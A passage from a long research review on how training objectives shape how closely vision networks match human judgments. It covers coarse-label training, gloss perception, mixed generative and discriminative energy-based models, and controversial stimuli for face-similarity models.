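All the networks trained with the same recipe, which included label smoothing. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' study, label smoothing lowered the unfitted score of a 1,000-class ResNet-50 by about five points. Here it may have lowered the scores of the 1,000-class networks more than those of the networks trained on coarse labels.

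### Agreement with the THINGS judgments

The human data came from Hebart and colleagues, who had used 4.7 million odd-one-out choices to derive 66 numbers for each of the 1,854 THINGS objects. Mehta and Bonner averaged a network's activations over all the photographs of each object and compared these averages with the human numbers by representational similarity analysis. They fitted no weights to the human data, but they did use the data for 370 objects to choose the best layer, and they reported the score on the other 1,484.

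The coarse networks matched people much better than the 1,000-class networks. An earlier version of the paper reports a correlation of 0.58 for a network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes and 0.39 for one trained on 1,000 classes, both on 380 test objects. All 18 networks trained on CLIP-derived classes, with as few as 2 classes and as many as 64, scored higher than all three 1,000-class networks.

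The coarse networks also scored highest in a comparison with ten ready-made networks, including CLIP, DINOv3 and several ImageNet classifiers. These classifiers were trained with other recipes, so label smoothing is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. Mehta and Bonner did not test whether the differences from the ready-made networks were statistically significant.

The networks trained on coarse labels beat CLIP's unfitted scores, but those scores understate what CLIP has learned, since it improved greatly after a linear fit to the odd-one-out judgments. The result shows that coarse training arranges objects in a more human-like way than CLIP's training does, but not that the coarse networks contain more information about the objects.

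Coarse labels also improved the match for ResNet-50, ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional design) and a vision transformer, but the researchers trained only one network of each type for each set of labels.

Networks trained on 10,000 photographs with coarse labels matched people better than a 1,000-class network trained on the full set. But the source network that supplied the labels had already learned from far more images, so this result does not show that 10,000 photographs contain enough information to produce the match.

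### What the controls rule out

To test whether any division into a few large classes would help, the researchers shrank the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels, computed principal components from the raw pixels, and split them at the medians as before. These classes reflect properties such as brightness and the layout of colour. Networks trained on them matched the higher visual areas of humans and macaques less well than an untrained network did, so classes have to capture more than simple image statistics to improve the match.

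The result could also depend on CLIP, so the researchers made labels from three other source networks and from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns into a hierarchy of broader and narrower kinds. The table shows how few classes it took to outscore 1,000-class training on the THINGS judgments.

| Source of the labels | How people contributed to the source | Fewest classes that outscored 1,000 |
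|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Captions | 2 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet labels | 2 |
| Supervised vision transformer | Category labels | 2 |
| DINOv3 | No labels or captions | 8 |
| WordNet | Hierarchy of nouns | 10 |

The effect therefore does not depend on CLIP, or on language training in general. AlexNet had learned the usual 1,000 categories, and its strongest components already contained the broad distinctions. A new network trained on those distinctions alone matched people better than one trained on the 1,000 categories.

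The WordNet labels best isolate the effect of how fine the labels are, because they only merge existing ImageNet categories. Labels based on principal components can also put two photographs from the same category in different classes, so they differ from the original labels in more than number. Training on 10, 20 or 57 WordNet classes beat training on the original 1,000, but training on two, three or four did not. The best number of classes could be between 64 and 1,000, a range the researchers did not test.

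Mehta and Bonner also made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or manufactured, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A language model proposed answers for each ImageNet category, and the researchers corrected them. The results were similar to those with labels from source networks, so the effect does not require a source network.

A final control tested whether coarse training merely discards the minor dimensions of a 1,000-class representation. The researchers reduced the representations from both kinds of network to their first few principal components. With three or more components, the coarse network matched people better. This rules out that explanation, but the 1,000-class network may still have the right dimensions in the wrong proportions. The control could not test this possibility, because dropping components does not change the relative strengths of those that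 remain. The researchers also took both representations from the layer that suited the coarse network best, which may have put the 1,000-class network at a disadvantage.

### Brain data and linear reweighting

Mehta and Bonner compared the networks with fMRI scans of eight people looking at natural scenes and electrode recordings from two macaques looking at objects. They used representational similarity analysis, which involved no fitting beyond the choice of layer. Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched responses in macaque IT and the human ventral stream, the pathway that supports object recognition, as well as or better than the 1,000-class networks did. In early visual areas, training of any kind made little difference, and in macaque V1 the untrained network did best.

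The researchers then repeated the human comparison with a linear fit, using ridge regression to predict each voxel's response from a network's features. The networks trained on coarse labels no longer had an advantage. In the ventral stream, networks trained on eight classes predicted responses nearly as well as those trained on 1,000, and networks trained on 32 classes did equally well.

Mehta and Bonner reasonably take this as further evidence that coarse labels are sufficient, but it also suggests that the fit hides an effect of the objective. Before the fit, some of the coarse networks matched the brain data significantly better than the 1,000-class network did. After it, they did no better, presumably because the regression could strengthen the broad distinctions that the 1,000-class network had learned but underweighted. However, the two analyses differ in more than the fit. Similarity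 analysis compares the distances between pictures across a whole brain region, whereas the regression predicts voxels one at a time.

Storrs and colleagues found that reweighting removed differences between architectures. This experiment changed the labels while keeping the architecture fixed, so it is more direct evidence that a linear fit can also remove differences between objectives.

The coarse networks' advantage was largest on the similarity judgments, but Mehta and Bonner did not test a linear fit on those judgments. A linear fit would probably shrink the advantage, because it would mostly strengthen the broad categories that coarse training has already strengthened. When the coarse labels come from AlexNet, the distinctions between categories are by construction linear directions in AlexNet's features, so a linear fit could amplify them in those features.

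The gap might not disappear completely, since a linear fit did little to improve one classifier's broad groupings in the AligNet study. Fitting the same matrix to Mehta and Bonner's coarse and 1,000-class networks would show how much of the advantage comes from the features learned in coarse training and how much from their weighting.

### Human judgment in the labels

None of the networks learned from similarity judgments, but the labels may have introduced human judgment indirectly. CLIP learned from captions, which reflect how people categorize things. If its first component separates natural from manufactured things, that may be partly because of how people describe them. A new network trained on that split then learns a distinction that people find important, so it scores well when compared with their similarity judgments.

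Mehta and Bonner point out that the source network supplies very little information about each photograph. With K classes, a label carries at most log₂K bits, which is three bits for eight classes and about ten for 1,000. They acknowledge that this limits only the information in each label, not the knowledge used to choose the classes. Similarly, if someone sorts a library into eight sections, each book's label carries at most three bits, but choosing the sections well may have required wide reading.

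The labels from DINOv3 are a better answer because it learned without captions or category names. Its labels gave a significant improvement with eight or more classes, but not with two or four. The effect therefore does not require explicit human labels, although they may make it possible with fewer classes.

Even the DINOv3 labels reflect some human choices. The components depend on which photographs the researchers analyse, and people chose the 1,000 categories that ImageNet is built around. More than a tenth of its pictures show dogs, for example. A collection with a different mix of subjects could have different main components and therefore different classes.

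The coarse networks matched people better than CLIP and DINOv3 did, so copying human knowledge from the source network also cannot explain the whole result. Keeping only a few major distinctions and training a new network to separate them sharply evidently improves the match too.

An earlier study of label level, *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations* (Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan, 2021), used categories named by people. It treated those names as part of the explanation for human-like representations, since everyday language exposes people to a hierarchy of categories. Networks with the same architecture were trained on the same photographs, using 30 ordinary labels such as "dog" and "van", 10 broader labels such as "mammal" and "vehicle", or both in sequence. The networks that learned the broad labels before the ordinary ones were the best at predicting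 both brain responses and similarity judgments.

Labels can also carry human knowledge without being broad. *Categories vs Semantic Features* compared two AlexNets trained on the same 330,000 images from 86 categories. One learned to name the category, and the other learned to list properties that people associate with it, such as descriptions and actions. The second network matched human similarity judgments better. Its labels were more detailed than category names, but they also indicated which categories are alike, because some properties are shared by several categories. Broad labels may help for the same reason. If so, what matters about Mehta and Bonner's labels is that they group related things, and using a small number of labels is only one way to do that.

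### Broad categories in the human data

The THINGS data may also favour networks trained on broad categories, because random triplets mostly test differences between kinds of object. The 66 numbers for each object summarise those judgments, and the correlation gives every pair of objects equal weight. If the 1,484 test objects fell into ten equal groups, only about 10% of the pairs would come from the same group. A network could score well by arranging the groups as people do, even if it arranged the objects within a group, such as animals, almost at random.

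Mehta and Bonner checked whether a few kinds of object were responsible for the advantage. When they scored each object separately, the eight-class network did better than the 1,000-class one on 82% of them, and better on average in every broad category, including animals, food and tools. The advantage is therefore widespread, but this does not answer the objection, because an object's score depends on its distances to all the others. A network can do well on "leopard" by placing it far from tools and vehicles, without placing it correctly among the cats.

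A match on broad categories does not guarantee a match on finer ones. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) reports that CLIP networks match the human THINGS data at both levels, whereas self-supervised networks trained only on images mainly capture its broad categories. Mehta and Bonner say that a handful of broad distinctions cannot account for people's ability to recognise many specific categories, which must require further learning.

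Judgments within a single category would test the coarse networks more strictly. An older experiment ran this kind of test with less extreme labels. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (Peterson, Soulos and colleagues, 2018) compared an Inception-V3 network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 labels with one trained on 308 everyday labels for the same categories, so that every breed of dog was labelled "dog". The unfitted features explained 38% of the variance in ratings of 120 animal photographs after training on the narrow labels and 57% after training on the everyday ones. Retraining the last part of the narrow-label network with everyday labels also raised its score to 57%.

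Broader labels can therefore improve the match within one category as well as between animals and tools. But 308 labels still separate many kinds of animal, while eight classes may group most of them together. The two networks' training may also have differed in other ways, because Peterson and colleagues downloaded the narrow-label network and trained the everyday-label network themselves. They note that a different network trained only on narrow labels had already explained the same ratings about as well as their everyday-label network.

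## Between classifying and generating: one network trained on mixtures of two objectives

A classifier learns to tell categories apart, whether its labels are broad or narrow. Generative training teaches a network which images are likely to occur, so that it can rebuild images or produce new ones. The generative network BiGAN nearly equalled a classifier on distortions but not on objects. Judgments of how shiny a surface looks provide stronger evidence for generative training.

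### Learning gloss without labels

How glossy a surface looks depends partly on its specular reflectance, which is how strongly it reflects light like a mirror. Its shape and the lighting also matter, so people often misjudge the material. Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021), in *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, asked whether a network trained without gloss labels would make the same mistakes.

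They rendered 10,000 images of bumpy surfaces with high or low specular reflectance, random colour and depth of relief, and one of six kinds of natural lighting. They then trained ten copies of PixelVAE, a generative network that compresses each image into ten numbers and learns to predict each pixel from those numbers and the preceding pixels. For comparison, they trained ten ResNets, each also with a ten-unit layer, to label the same images as high or low gloss.

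To predict gloss from either network, the researchers found the boundary in its ten-dimensional space that best separated high from low reflectance. An image's predicted gloss was its distance from this boundary. The researchers fitted the boundary to the physical reflectance of the surfaces, without using human ratings.

Both kinds of network separated the two types of surface with over 99% accuracy, but PixelVAE better predicted how glossy the surfaces looked to people. Twenty observers rated 50 new surfaces from 1 (matte) to 6 (glossy). PixelVAE's predictions explained 84% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 73% for the true reflectance and 40% for the ResNet's predictions.

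People also judged sequences of seven surfaces that differed only in how bumpy they were. They usually judged the bumpier surfaces glossier, although in 7 of the 20 sequences they saw the most gloss at an intermediate bumpiness. PixelVAE predicted these errors well, with a median R² of 0.71. The ResNet's median was −1.45, much worse than predicting the same gloss for every surface. The researchers chose sequences on which the two networks disagreed, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary surfaces.

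PixelVAE and the ResNet also differ in architecture, and the ResNet had learned only to tell two classes apart. Richer labels seem to help. On pairs of surfaces with the same material but different relief or lighting, a ResNet trained to name ImageNet objects correlated with people at 0.64, close to PixelVAE's 0.70.

Human-like errors may not require generative training. Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues (2026), in *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks*, collected gloss judgments of 3,888 images covering 36 shapes and 36 kinds of lighting, and fitted small networks to the judgments. On shapes or lighting left out of the fit, a network with a single filter correlated with people's judgments at 0.65. This was higher than for any network trained to estimate physical reflectance, which is part of inverse rendering. The most accurate of those networks correlated at about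 0.9 with the true reflectance but below 0.5 with people's judgments.

The single filter responds mainly to bright spots and diagonal streaks. It predicted another group's ratings of 42,120 rendered images about as well as it had predicted the original judgments, which is unusually good for unfamiliar stimuli. This suggests that fairly simple image features can account for many of the errors people make.

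### A classifier that also scores images

Comparing the two objectives fairly requires a single architecture that can learn from either. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, by Chang Ortega and colleagues, uses joint energy-based models for this purpose. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, by Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), showed how to train an ordinary classifier as such a model.

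A classifier gives each category a number, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so classification does not determine the overall level of the logits. A joint energy-based model uses that level to score the image itself:

E(x) = −log Σᵧ exp(f(x)[y])

Here f(x)[y] is the logit of category y for image x, and E(x) is the image's energy. Images with lower energy are more probable:

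p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z is the total of exp(−E) over all possible images, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a network classifies images as either "cat" or "dog". It gives one image logits of 2 and 0, and another logits of 5 and 3. Both images get a 0.88 probability of showing a cat. But their energies are −2.13 and −5.13, so the network assigns the second image about 20 times the probability of the first.

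The probability of an image and its label together splits into two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The term log p(y | x) is the usual classification objective, and log p(x) is the generative one. Z is impossible to compute, so training uses an approximation that lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images the network generates. The network generates an image by altering a starting image in 20 small steps towards lower energy, adding random noise at each step.

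Chang Ortega and colleagues trained networks to maximise a mixture of the two terms:

L = α (‖∇L_D‖ / ‖∇L_G‖) L_G + (1 − α) L_D

L_D is the average of the classification term over the training images, and L_G is the average of the generative term. The gradients ∇L_D and ∇L_G specify how each objective would change the network's weights, and ‖ ‖ is the size of that change. Without rescaling, if the generative gradient were 100 times as large as the other, an equal mixture would be almost entirely generative. The ratio in the formula makes the two gradients the same size, so the objectives have equal influence at α = 0.5, and the generative one has four times as much at α = 0.8.

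The researchers used 11 values of α, from 0 (classification only) to 1 (generation only) in steps of 0.1. They trained one family of networks on ImageNet, one on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and one on the rendered surfaces from the gloss study. The networks within each family shared the same architecture and training images.

### Six comparisons with people

The table lists the tests, what each one measures in the network, and the mixture that came closest to people.

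| Test | What it measures | Best α | Human reference | Test images compared with training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted patches | Distances between internal features | 0.6 | 83% | Out of distribution |
| Gloss ratings | Linear readout of internal features | 0.5 | None (highest possible correlation is 1) | New renderings, some with higher reflectance |
| Uncertainty about categories | Output probabilities | 0.8 | 0.55 | Held out, same source |
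| Errors on altered images | Output choices | 0.5–0.6 | 0.39 | Out of distribution |
| Shape against texture | Output choices | 0.5–0.6 | 96% | Out of distribution |
| Diagnostic image regions | Influence of each pixel | 0.3 | 1 (after scaling) | Same kind of photograph |

The paper graphs the scores at α = 0 and α = 1 without giving the numbers, but it reports that neither value was best on any test.

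None of the tests fits a readout to human data. The distortion test weights all features equally, the gloss test again trains its readout on physical reflectance, and the other four tests use the network's own outputs. Human data affect the results only through the choice of the best of 11 mixtures.

Human data may have influenced the ImageNet networks indirectly. They receive images compressed by a ready-made autoencoder, and developers often train such autoencoders with a perceptual measure fitted to human judgments, such as LPIPS. But all 11 mixtures use the same autoencoder, so it cannot by itself explain the differences between them. The autoencoder alone also scored below the mixed networks.

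**Distorted patches.** On the BAPPS judgments, the network at α = 0.6 had the highest score of all for choosing the less distorted of two patches. On a second task, predicting whether people could see a difference between a patch and its distorted copy, it scored 57.5%, close to the best ready-made classifier's 58.4%. The human reference of 83% applies only to the manufactured distortions.

With the architecture fixed, the network trained only to classify predicted human ratings better than the one trained only to generate, reversing the original result. The network trained on an equal mixture of the two objectives did best, and it also beat newly trained versions of PixelVAE and the ResNet. At least some of PixelVAE's original advantage therefore seems to have come from its architecture.

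This is inconclusive because the researchers used only the ratings of 50 surfaces and did not repeat the test with increasingly bumpy surfaces, on which the supervised network had failed most clearly. The purely generative network may also be a poor example of its kind. In *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list unstable training and poor image quality among the weaknesses of joint energy-based models.

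The test of uncertainty uses CIFAR-10's 10,000 test photographs, each of which about 51 people had already sorted into a category. The score is the cross-entropy, −Σ p log q, where p is the share of people who chose a category and q is the network's probability for it. A lower score means a closer match. If 80% of people choose "cat" and 20% choose "dog", a network that gives 0.8 and 0.2 scores 0.50, while one that gives 0.99 and 0.01 scores 0.93.

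This measure heavily penalises overconfidence. Grathwohl and colleagues had already found that energy-based training makes a network's confidence match its accuracy better. The mixture at α = 0.8 may therefore have done well because it was less confident in general, even if it was no better at identifying which photographs people find ambiguous. Making the pure classifier's probabilities less extreme, without retraining it, would test this explanation.

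**Errors on altered images.** People and networks sorted pictures into 16 categories after changes such as added noise, rotation or reduction to a silhouette. The score, called error consistency, measures whether they fail on the same pictures:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A person and a network agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time, they will agree on 68% of pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.375. The networks trained on a mixture of the two objectives did better than those trained on either one alone, but worse than large image generators.

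The shape-bias test uses pictures that combine the outline of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape, among those that follow either shape or texture. It rose steadily with α and reached nearly 0.7, so this measure alone does not favor an intermediate mixture. The paper still places the best α near 0.5 or 0.6, presumably because it also considers how accurately the networks name the objects.

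People had marked the diagnostic regions of ImageNet photographs, the parts that helped them recognise the object. The researchers compared these marks with maps of the pixels that most affected each network. At α = 0 the maps were scattered, at α = 0.3 they concentrated on the object, and at higher values they became less focused again.

The purely generative network can't be compared fairly with the others in some of these tests. At α = 1, training does not teach the network which output stands for which category, so its category choices are essentially arbitrary. The researchers therefore leave it out of part of the shape analysis. The same problem affects the tests of uncertainty and of errors on altered images.

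### How much blurring can explain

Earlier results on two of the six tests, errors on altered images and shape against texture, had seemed to favour generative models strongly. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) used text-to-image generators as classifiers. Google's Imagen followed shape in 99% of decisions and had an error consistency of 0.31. The figures for Stable Diffusion were 93% and 0.26.

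Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels before processing it. This acts as a low-pass filter, removing fine detail but keeping broad shapes. They applied several such filters to the test pictures and gave the filtered pictures to an OpenCLIP network trained to match images with text. They did not retrain the network.

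| Classifier | Error consistency | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Some of these filters were fitted to the benchmark, but the main result doesn't depend on fitting. The researchers chose the amount of blur that gave the best error consistency, and they trained the learned filter on the same human responses they used to score it. The 64-pixel size, however, came from Imagen, and shrinking alone beat Imagen's error consistency. Another filter, based on 1979 measurements of how well people see stripes of different widths, reached 0.365.

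The filters probably help because people in these experiments saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, and the visual system passes on little fine detail in that time. Lower accuracy may also explain part of the gain. Error consistency can reach its maximum only when a network is about as accurate as people, and blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to exactly the human average.

Wolff and colleagues conclude that Imagen's low resolution, not its generative objective, explains its human-like behaviour. But their experiments show only that low resolution is enough to produce such behaviour in another network. Confirming that it explains Imagen's behaviour would require testing a version that works with full-sized pictures.

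All the networks in a family received images of the same resolution, so input resolution cannot explain the differences between the 11 mixtures. But generative training may itself reduce a network's reliance on fine detail. When Chang Ortega and colleagues altered the shape-texture pictures step by step towards lower energy, networks with α of 0.3 or more classified them by shape more often. The steps weakened fine texture and preserved the overall shape, much as blurring does. If blurred pictures made the pure classifier as human-like as the mixtures, generative training would be only one of several ways to get the same result on these two tests.

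### Whether the best mixtures point to one principle

Chang Ortega and colleagues argue that human-like vision comes from balancing the two objectives. The experiments do show that adding some generative training to a classifier can bring it closer to people. Because the architecture and images stayed the same and nothing was fitted to human judgments, this is good evidence that the objective matters.

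The best mixture never fell at either end, but this is fairly weak evidence that mixing the objectives helps. If the best of the 11 values were picked at random for each test, it would lie between the ends on all six tests about 30% of the time. The purely generative network also had almost no chance of scoring best on the three tests that depend on category choices or probabilities. Four of the best values lie near 0.5 or 0.6, which is more persuasive, although one of these is the doubtful value for shape against texture.

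The researchers suggest that the best α is higher for tasks that depend more on the image itself and less on its category. They acknowledge that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. It fits the low value for diagnostic regions, since people mark the parts that identify the object, but it fits the other values less well. Judging distortions requires no categories, yet its best α is 0.6, lower than the 0.8 for choosing among ten categories.

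That comparison is also uncertain because the 0.8 comes from networks trained on CIFAR-10 and the 0.6 from networks trained on ImageNet. The best values in the four tests of the ImageNet networks range from 0.3 to 0.6. People use one visual system for all these tasks, so a single mixture that came close to the best result on every test would be stronger evidence for a common principle than a different best mixture for each test.

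The six tests also leave out judgments of which objects are alike. In a 2024 study that the paper cites, Linhardt and colleagues found that latent diffusion models, a widely used kind of image generator, matched human choices of the odd one out of three objects no better than ordinary ImageNet classifiers did. Those models differ from the classifiers in more than their objective, so we would need to test the 11 mixtures on the same kind of triplets to learn whether some generative training also helps with these judgments.

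## Six face models with one architecture and no fitting to human judgments

The experiments on mixed objectives used one architecture and no fitting to human judgments, but they did not measure how alike people find two different things. Researchers have measured this for faces, using networks that differ mainly in their training objectives and images.

In Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2022), *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance*, 26 people viewed pairs of computer-generated faces on a large touchscreen and dragged each pair up or down according to how different the two faces looked. The 232 pairs came from the Basel Face Model, a graphics model based on three-dimensional scans of 200 adults. It describes a face by 199 numbers for shape and 199 for texture (the colouring of the skin), and generates an image from them.

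The researchers compared the judgments with 16 models. These included VGG-16 networks trained to identify people or to name objects, a direct comparison of pixels, and GIST, a hand-designed summary of the contrast in an image. One model used no image and measured only the distance between two faces' 398 numbers. A VGG-16 trained to identify people from photographs did best, but several very different models came close, including GIST, which has no features specific to faces.

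The models were hard to separate because their predictions were similar, with an average correlation of 0.81. A weighted combination of all 16 did no better than the best single model. All the faces looked straight ahead under the same lighting, and Jozwik and colleagues acknowledge that this made it harder to reject models that rely on simple image properties.

*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, by Guo and colleagues, suggests two reasons for such ties. First, flexible networks may make similar predictions for images like those they learned from. Second, two faces that differ in shape usually differ in colour and fine detail too, so a model that responds only to fine detail can rank pairs of faces much as people do.

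### Images made to divide the models

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing images on which the models disagree. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) did this in *Controversial stimuli* with networks that recognise handwritten digits. If one network labels an image a 7 and another labels it a 3, a person's answer counts against at least one of them.

They scored how controversial an image x is for networks A and B with

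c(x) = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}

where p_A(7) is the probability that network A gives to the image containing a 7. Suppose A gives 0.9 to 7 and 0.1 to 3, while B gives 0.8 to 3 and 0.05 to 7. The four terms are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, so the score is 0.8. Because the score is the smallest term, it is high only if both networks are confident and they disagree.

The researchers started with random noise and used gradient ascent. They repeatedly calculated how a small change to each pixel would affect the score, then adjusted all the pixels slightly to raise it. They accepted images that scored at least 0.75.

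Thirty people then rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits. When both networks were ordinary classifiers, people usually saw no digit in the images, so neither network matched their judgments. The best of the nine models was generative, with a separate autoencoder for each digit.

A second experiment compared seven models of small photographs. A joint energy-based model, the kind Chang Ortega and colleagues later used for their mixtures, predicted people's answers best overall. It beat an ordinary classifier with the same architecture, but on the controversial images alone it did no better than classifiers trained to resist small adversarial changes. A VGG-16 first trained on ImageNet did best on the ordinary photographs. No model reached the noise ceiling in either experiment.

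Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, have since adapted the method to make images on which people disagree with one another. For similarity judgments, the models must predict different distances instead of different labels. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, worked out how to make stimuli for this and tried them on faces. The 2026 study by Guo and colleagues uses the same six kinds of network with far more faces and people.

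### Four objectives and three sources of images

All six networks use the VGG-16 architecture and take 128-by-128-pixel images. They differ in their training images and in what they were trained to output.

| Objective | Training images | What the network learned to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Face identification | Photographs of 8,631 people | Which person it is |
| Face identification | Synthetic faces of 8,631 invented people | Which invented person it is |
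| Autoencoding | The same photographs, without names | The image, rebuilt from 500 numbers |
| Autoencoding | 3.3 million other synthetic faces | The image, rebuilt from 500 numbers |
| Inverse rendering | The same 3.3 million synthetic faces | The numbers used to draw the face |
| Object naming | ImageNet photographs | Which of 1,000 categories it shows |

The synthetic faces all come from the Basel Face Model. For the identification network, each invented person has a fixed shape and texture and appears in 363 images with different expressions, head positions and lighting.

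Rendering means computing a picture from a description of a scene. Inverse rendering goes the other way, from the picture to the description. Here the description consists of 508 numbers in six groups, for shape, texture, expression, head position, light intensity and light direction. For each image, training reduces

L = Σ_g (1/d_g) Σₖ (ŷ_gk − y_gk)² / σ²_gk

where y_gk is the true value of number k in group g, ŷ_gk is the network's estimate, σ²_gk is that number's variance and d_g is how many numbers the group has. Dividing by d_g gives the three numbers for light direction as much total influence as the 199 for shape. A network that always guessed the average would score about 6, and the trained network scored 2.31 on new images.

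Theorists have long proposed that vision works somewhat like inverse rendering, by inferring the causes of an image. An inverse-rendering network separates the shape of a face from the lighting because it has to output them separately. An autoencoder also has to preserve information about both, but it can encode that information in any form that lets it rebuild the image.

### The task and the score

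In the 2026 study, 864 people judged 72 sets of faces, with a separate group of 12 people for each set. There were 12 random and 12 controversial sets for each of three kinds of face. Each set had 72 pairs of faces, divided into 12 trials. On each trial, a participant arranged six pairs on a vertical scale from "same person" to the most dissimilar pair on the screen.

A network ranks the six pairs by the squared distance between the two faces' activations in one layer. The score is the rank correlation with the participant's order:

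ρ = 1 − Σd²/35

where d is the difference between a pair's positions in the two orders. If the orders are identical except that two neighbouring pairs have changed places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.94. Using ranks removes the need for one small fit. Jozwik and colleagues had found that their models predicted people better after they fitted an S-shaped curve to the distances, but a curve that only rises cannot change the order of the pairs.

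To compare networks statistically, Guo and colleagues converted each trial's correlation to Fisher's z, which is ½ ln[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)]. For moderate correlations, z is close to ρ (a ρ of 0.3 gives a z of 0.31). But z is infinite for a perfect match, so they capped ρ just below 1, which gives a z of about 7.3. The order with one swap gives a z of only 1.8. A network could therefore raise its average z by 0.1 by replacing that order with a perfect match in one of every 55 trials. Differences in z are useful for ranking the networks, but a given difference in z does not correspond to a fixed difference in correlation.

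### Finding faces that separate six networks

A controversial set has to separate six networks at once, each with 16 layers. The researchers trained several copies of each network from different random starting weights. They then treated each network in turn as if it were the true model of human perception and defined the utility of a set of faces for that network as

u = f(how well its retrained copy predicts it − how well the best rival predicts it)

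with f(x) = −e^(−10x). "Predicts" here means the correlation between two networks' distances for the six pairs in a trial, averaged over the 12 trials. The total utility is the average of u over all six networks and all their layers. Since nobody knows in advance which layer is most like human perception, the copy and the rivals may each use whichever layer predicts best.

The first term guards against the search picking faces for which a network's distances depend on its random starting weights. Such faces would separate individual networks without providing evidence about their objectives.

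The function f directs the search towards the networks that are hardest to tell apart. Suppose a copy predicts a network at 0.90 and the best rival at 0.95. The difference is −0.05 and u is −1.65. If the search lowers the rival to 0.80, u rises to −0.37. Lowering it to 0.30 would raise u only to about zero, so further separating two networks that are already easy to tell apart adds little to u.

Each search began with 144 random faces. The researchers used a version of the graphics software that can calculate how each pixel changes with each number describing a face. This let them calculate how those numbers affected the utility, through the image and the networks, and adjust the numbers instead of the pixels. They evaluated each step on ten slightly shifted versions of the images to keep the result from depending on exact pixel positions.

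Left unrestricted, the search quickly produced distorted, caricature-like faces. For the Basel faces, the researchers prevented this by setting each number to

α = 2 tanh(α′)

and letting the search change α′. However large α′ becomes, α stays within two standard deviations of the average face. Photorealistic faces, which came from the image generator StyleGAN3, have no such simple limits. For these the researchers added to the utility the average of log p, where p is the probability, based on a face detector, that an image shows a face. A probability of 0.99 gives a log of −0.01 and a probability of 0.01 gives −4.6, so images that stop looking like faces are costly.

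They made 36 controversial sets of each kind, discarded those with visible flaws, and kept 12 with good model recovery.

In the 2022 study's simulations, changing only the texture of the faces separated the networks nearly as well as changing texture and shape together, while changing only the shape worked much less well. Controversial frontal faces are therefore probably a better test of how networks and people weigh differences in colouring than of how they weigh differences in facial structure.

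### Frontal faces

The next table shows how far each network fell below the lower bound of the noise ceiling, in Fisher's z. Smaller numbers are better.

| Network | Frontal, random | Frontal, controversial | Turned, random | Turned, controversial | Photorealistic, random | Photorealistic, controversial | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object naming | 0.202 | 0.275 | 0.535 | 0.609 | 0.534 | 0.523 | 0.443 |
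| Identification, photographs | 0.147 | 0.292 | 0.601 | 0.723 | 0.420 | 0.572 | 0.456 |
| Inverse rendering, synthetic | 0.158 | 0.246 | 0.501 | 0.476 | 0.593 | 0.813 | 0.462 |
| Autoencoding, photographs | 0.140 | 0.277 | 0.507 | 0.471 | 0.707 | 0.837 | 0.487 |
| Identification, synthetic | 0.185 | 0.377 | 0.502 | 0.534 | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.501 |
| Autoencoding, synthetic | 0.189 | 0.501 | 0.568 | 0.791 | 0.716 | 0.800 | 0.591 |

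On random frontal faces, the best and worst networks were only 0.06 apart, and no two networks differed significantly. Jozwik and colleagues had found the same tie. On controversial frontal faces, the gap grew to 0.26. The two networks trained on synthetic faces for identification and autoencoding did clearly worse than the other four, which were too close to rank.

In the 2022 experiment, inverse rendering significantly outperformed all five other models on a controversial set of frontal faces, and did so again on a second set with 30 new participants. In the later experiment, with 12 sets and 144 participants, its lead over the three networks trained on photographs shrank to between 0.03 and 0.05 and was no longer significant. One or two sets, even carefully optimised ones, were evidently too few to establish a single best model.

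### Turned faces

For the second kind of face, the researchers turned the two heads in each pair to angles 45 degrees apart. In one trial, for example, every left-hand face was turned 39 degrees one way and every right-hand face 6 degrees the other way. All six pairs in a trial had the same two angles, so participants could not use the difference in angle to judge which pair was most alike. The turn makes comparing pixels directly less useful, because the same nose appears in a different place and from a different side in the two images.

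Some of the networks now scored differently even on random faces. On controversial faces, the inverse-rendering network and the autoencoder trained on photographs scored almost the same and beat the other four. The gap between the best and worst networks was 0.32.

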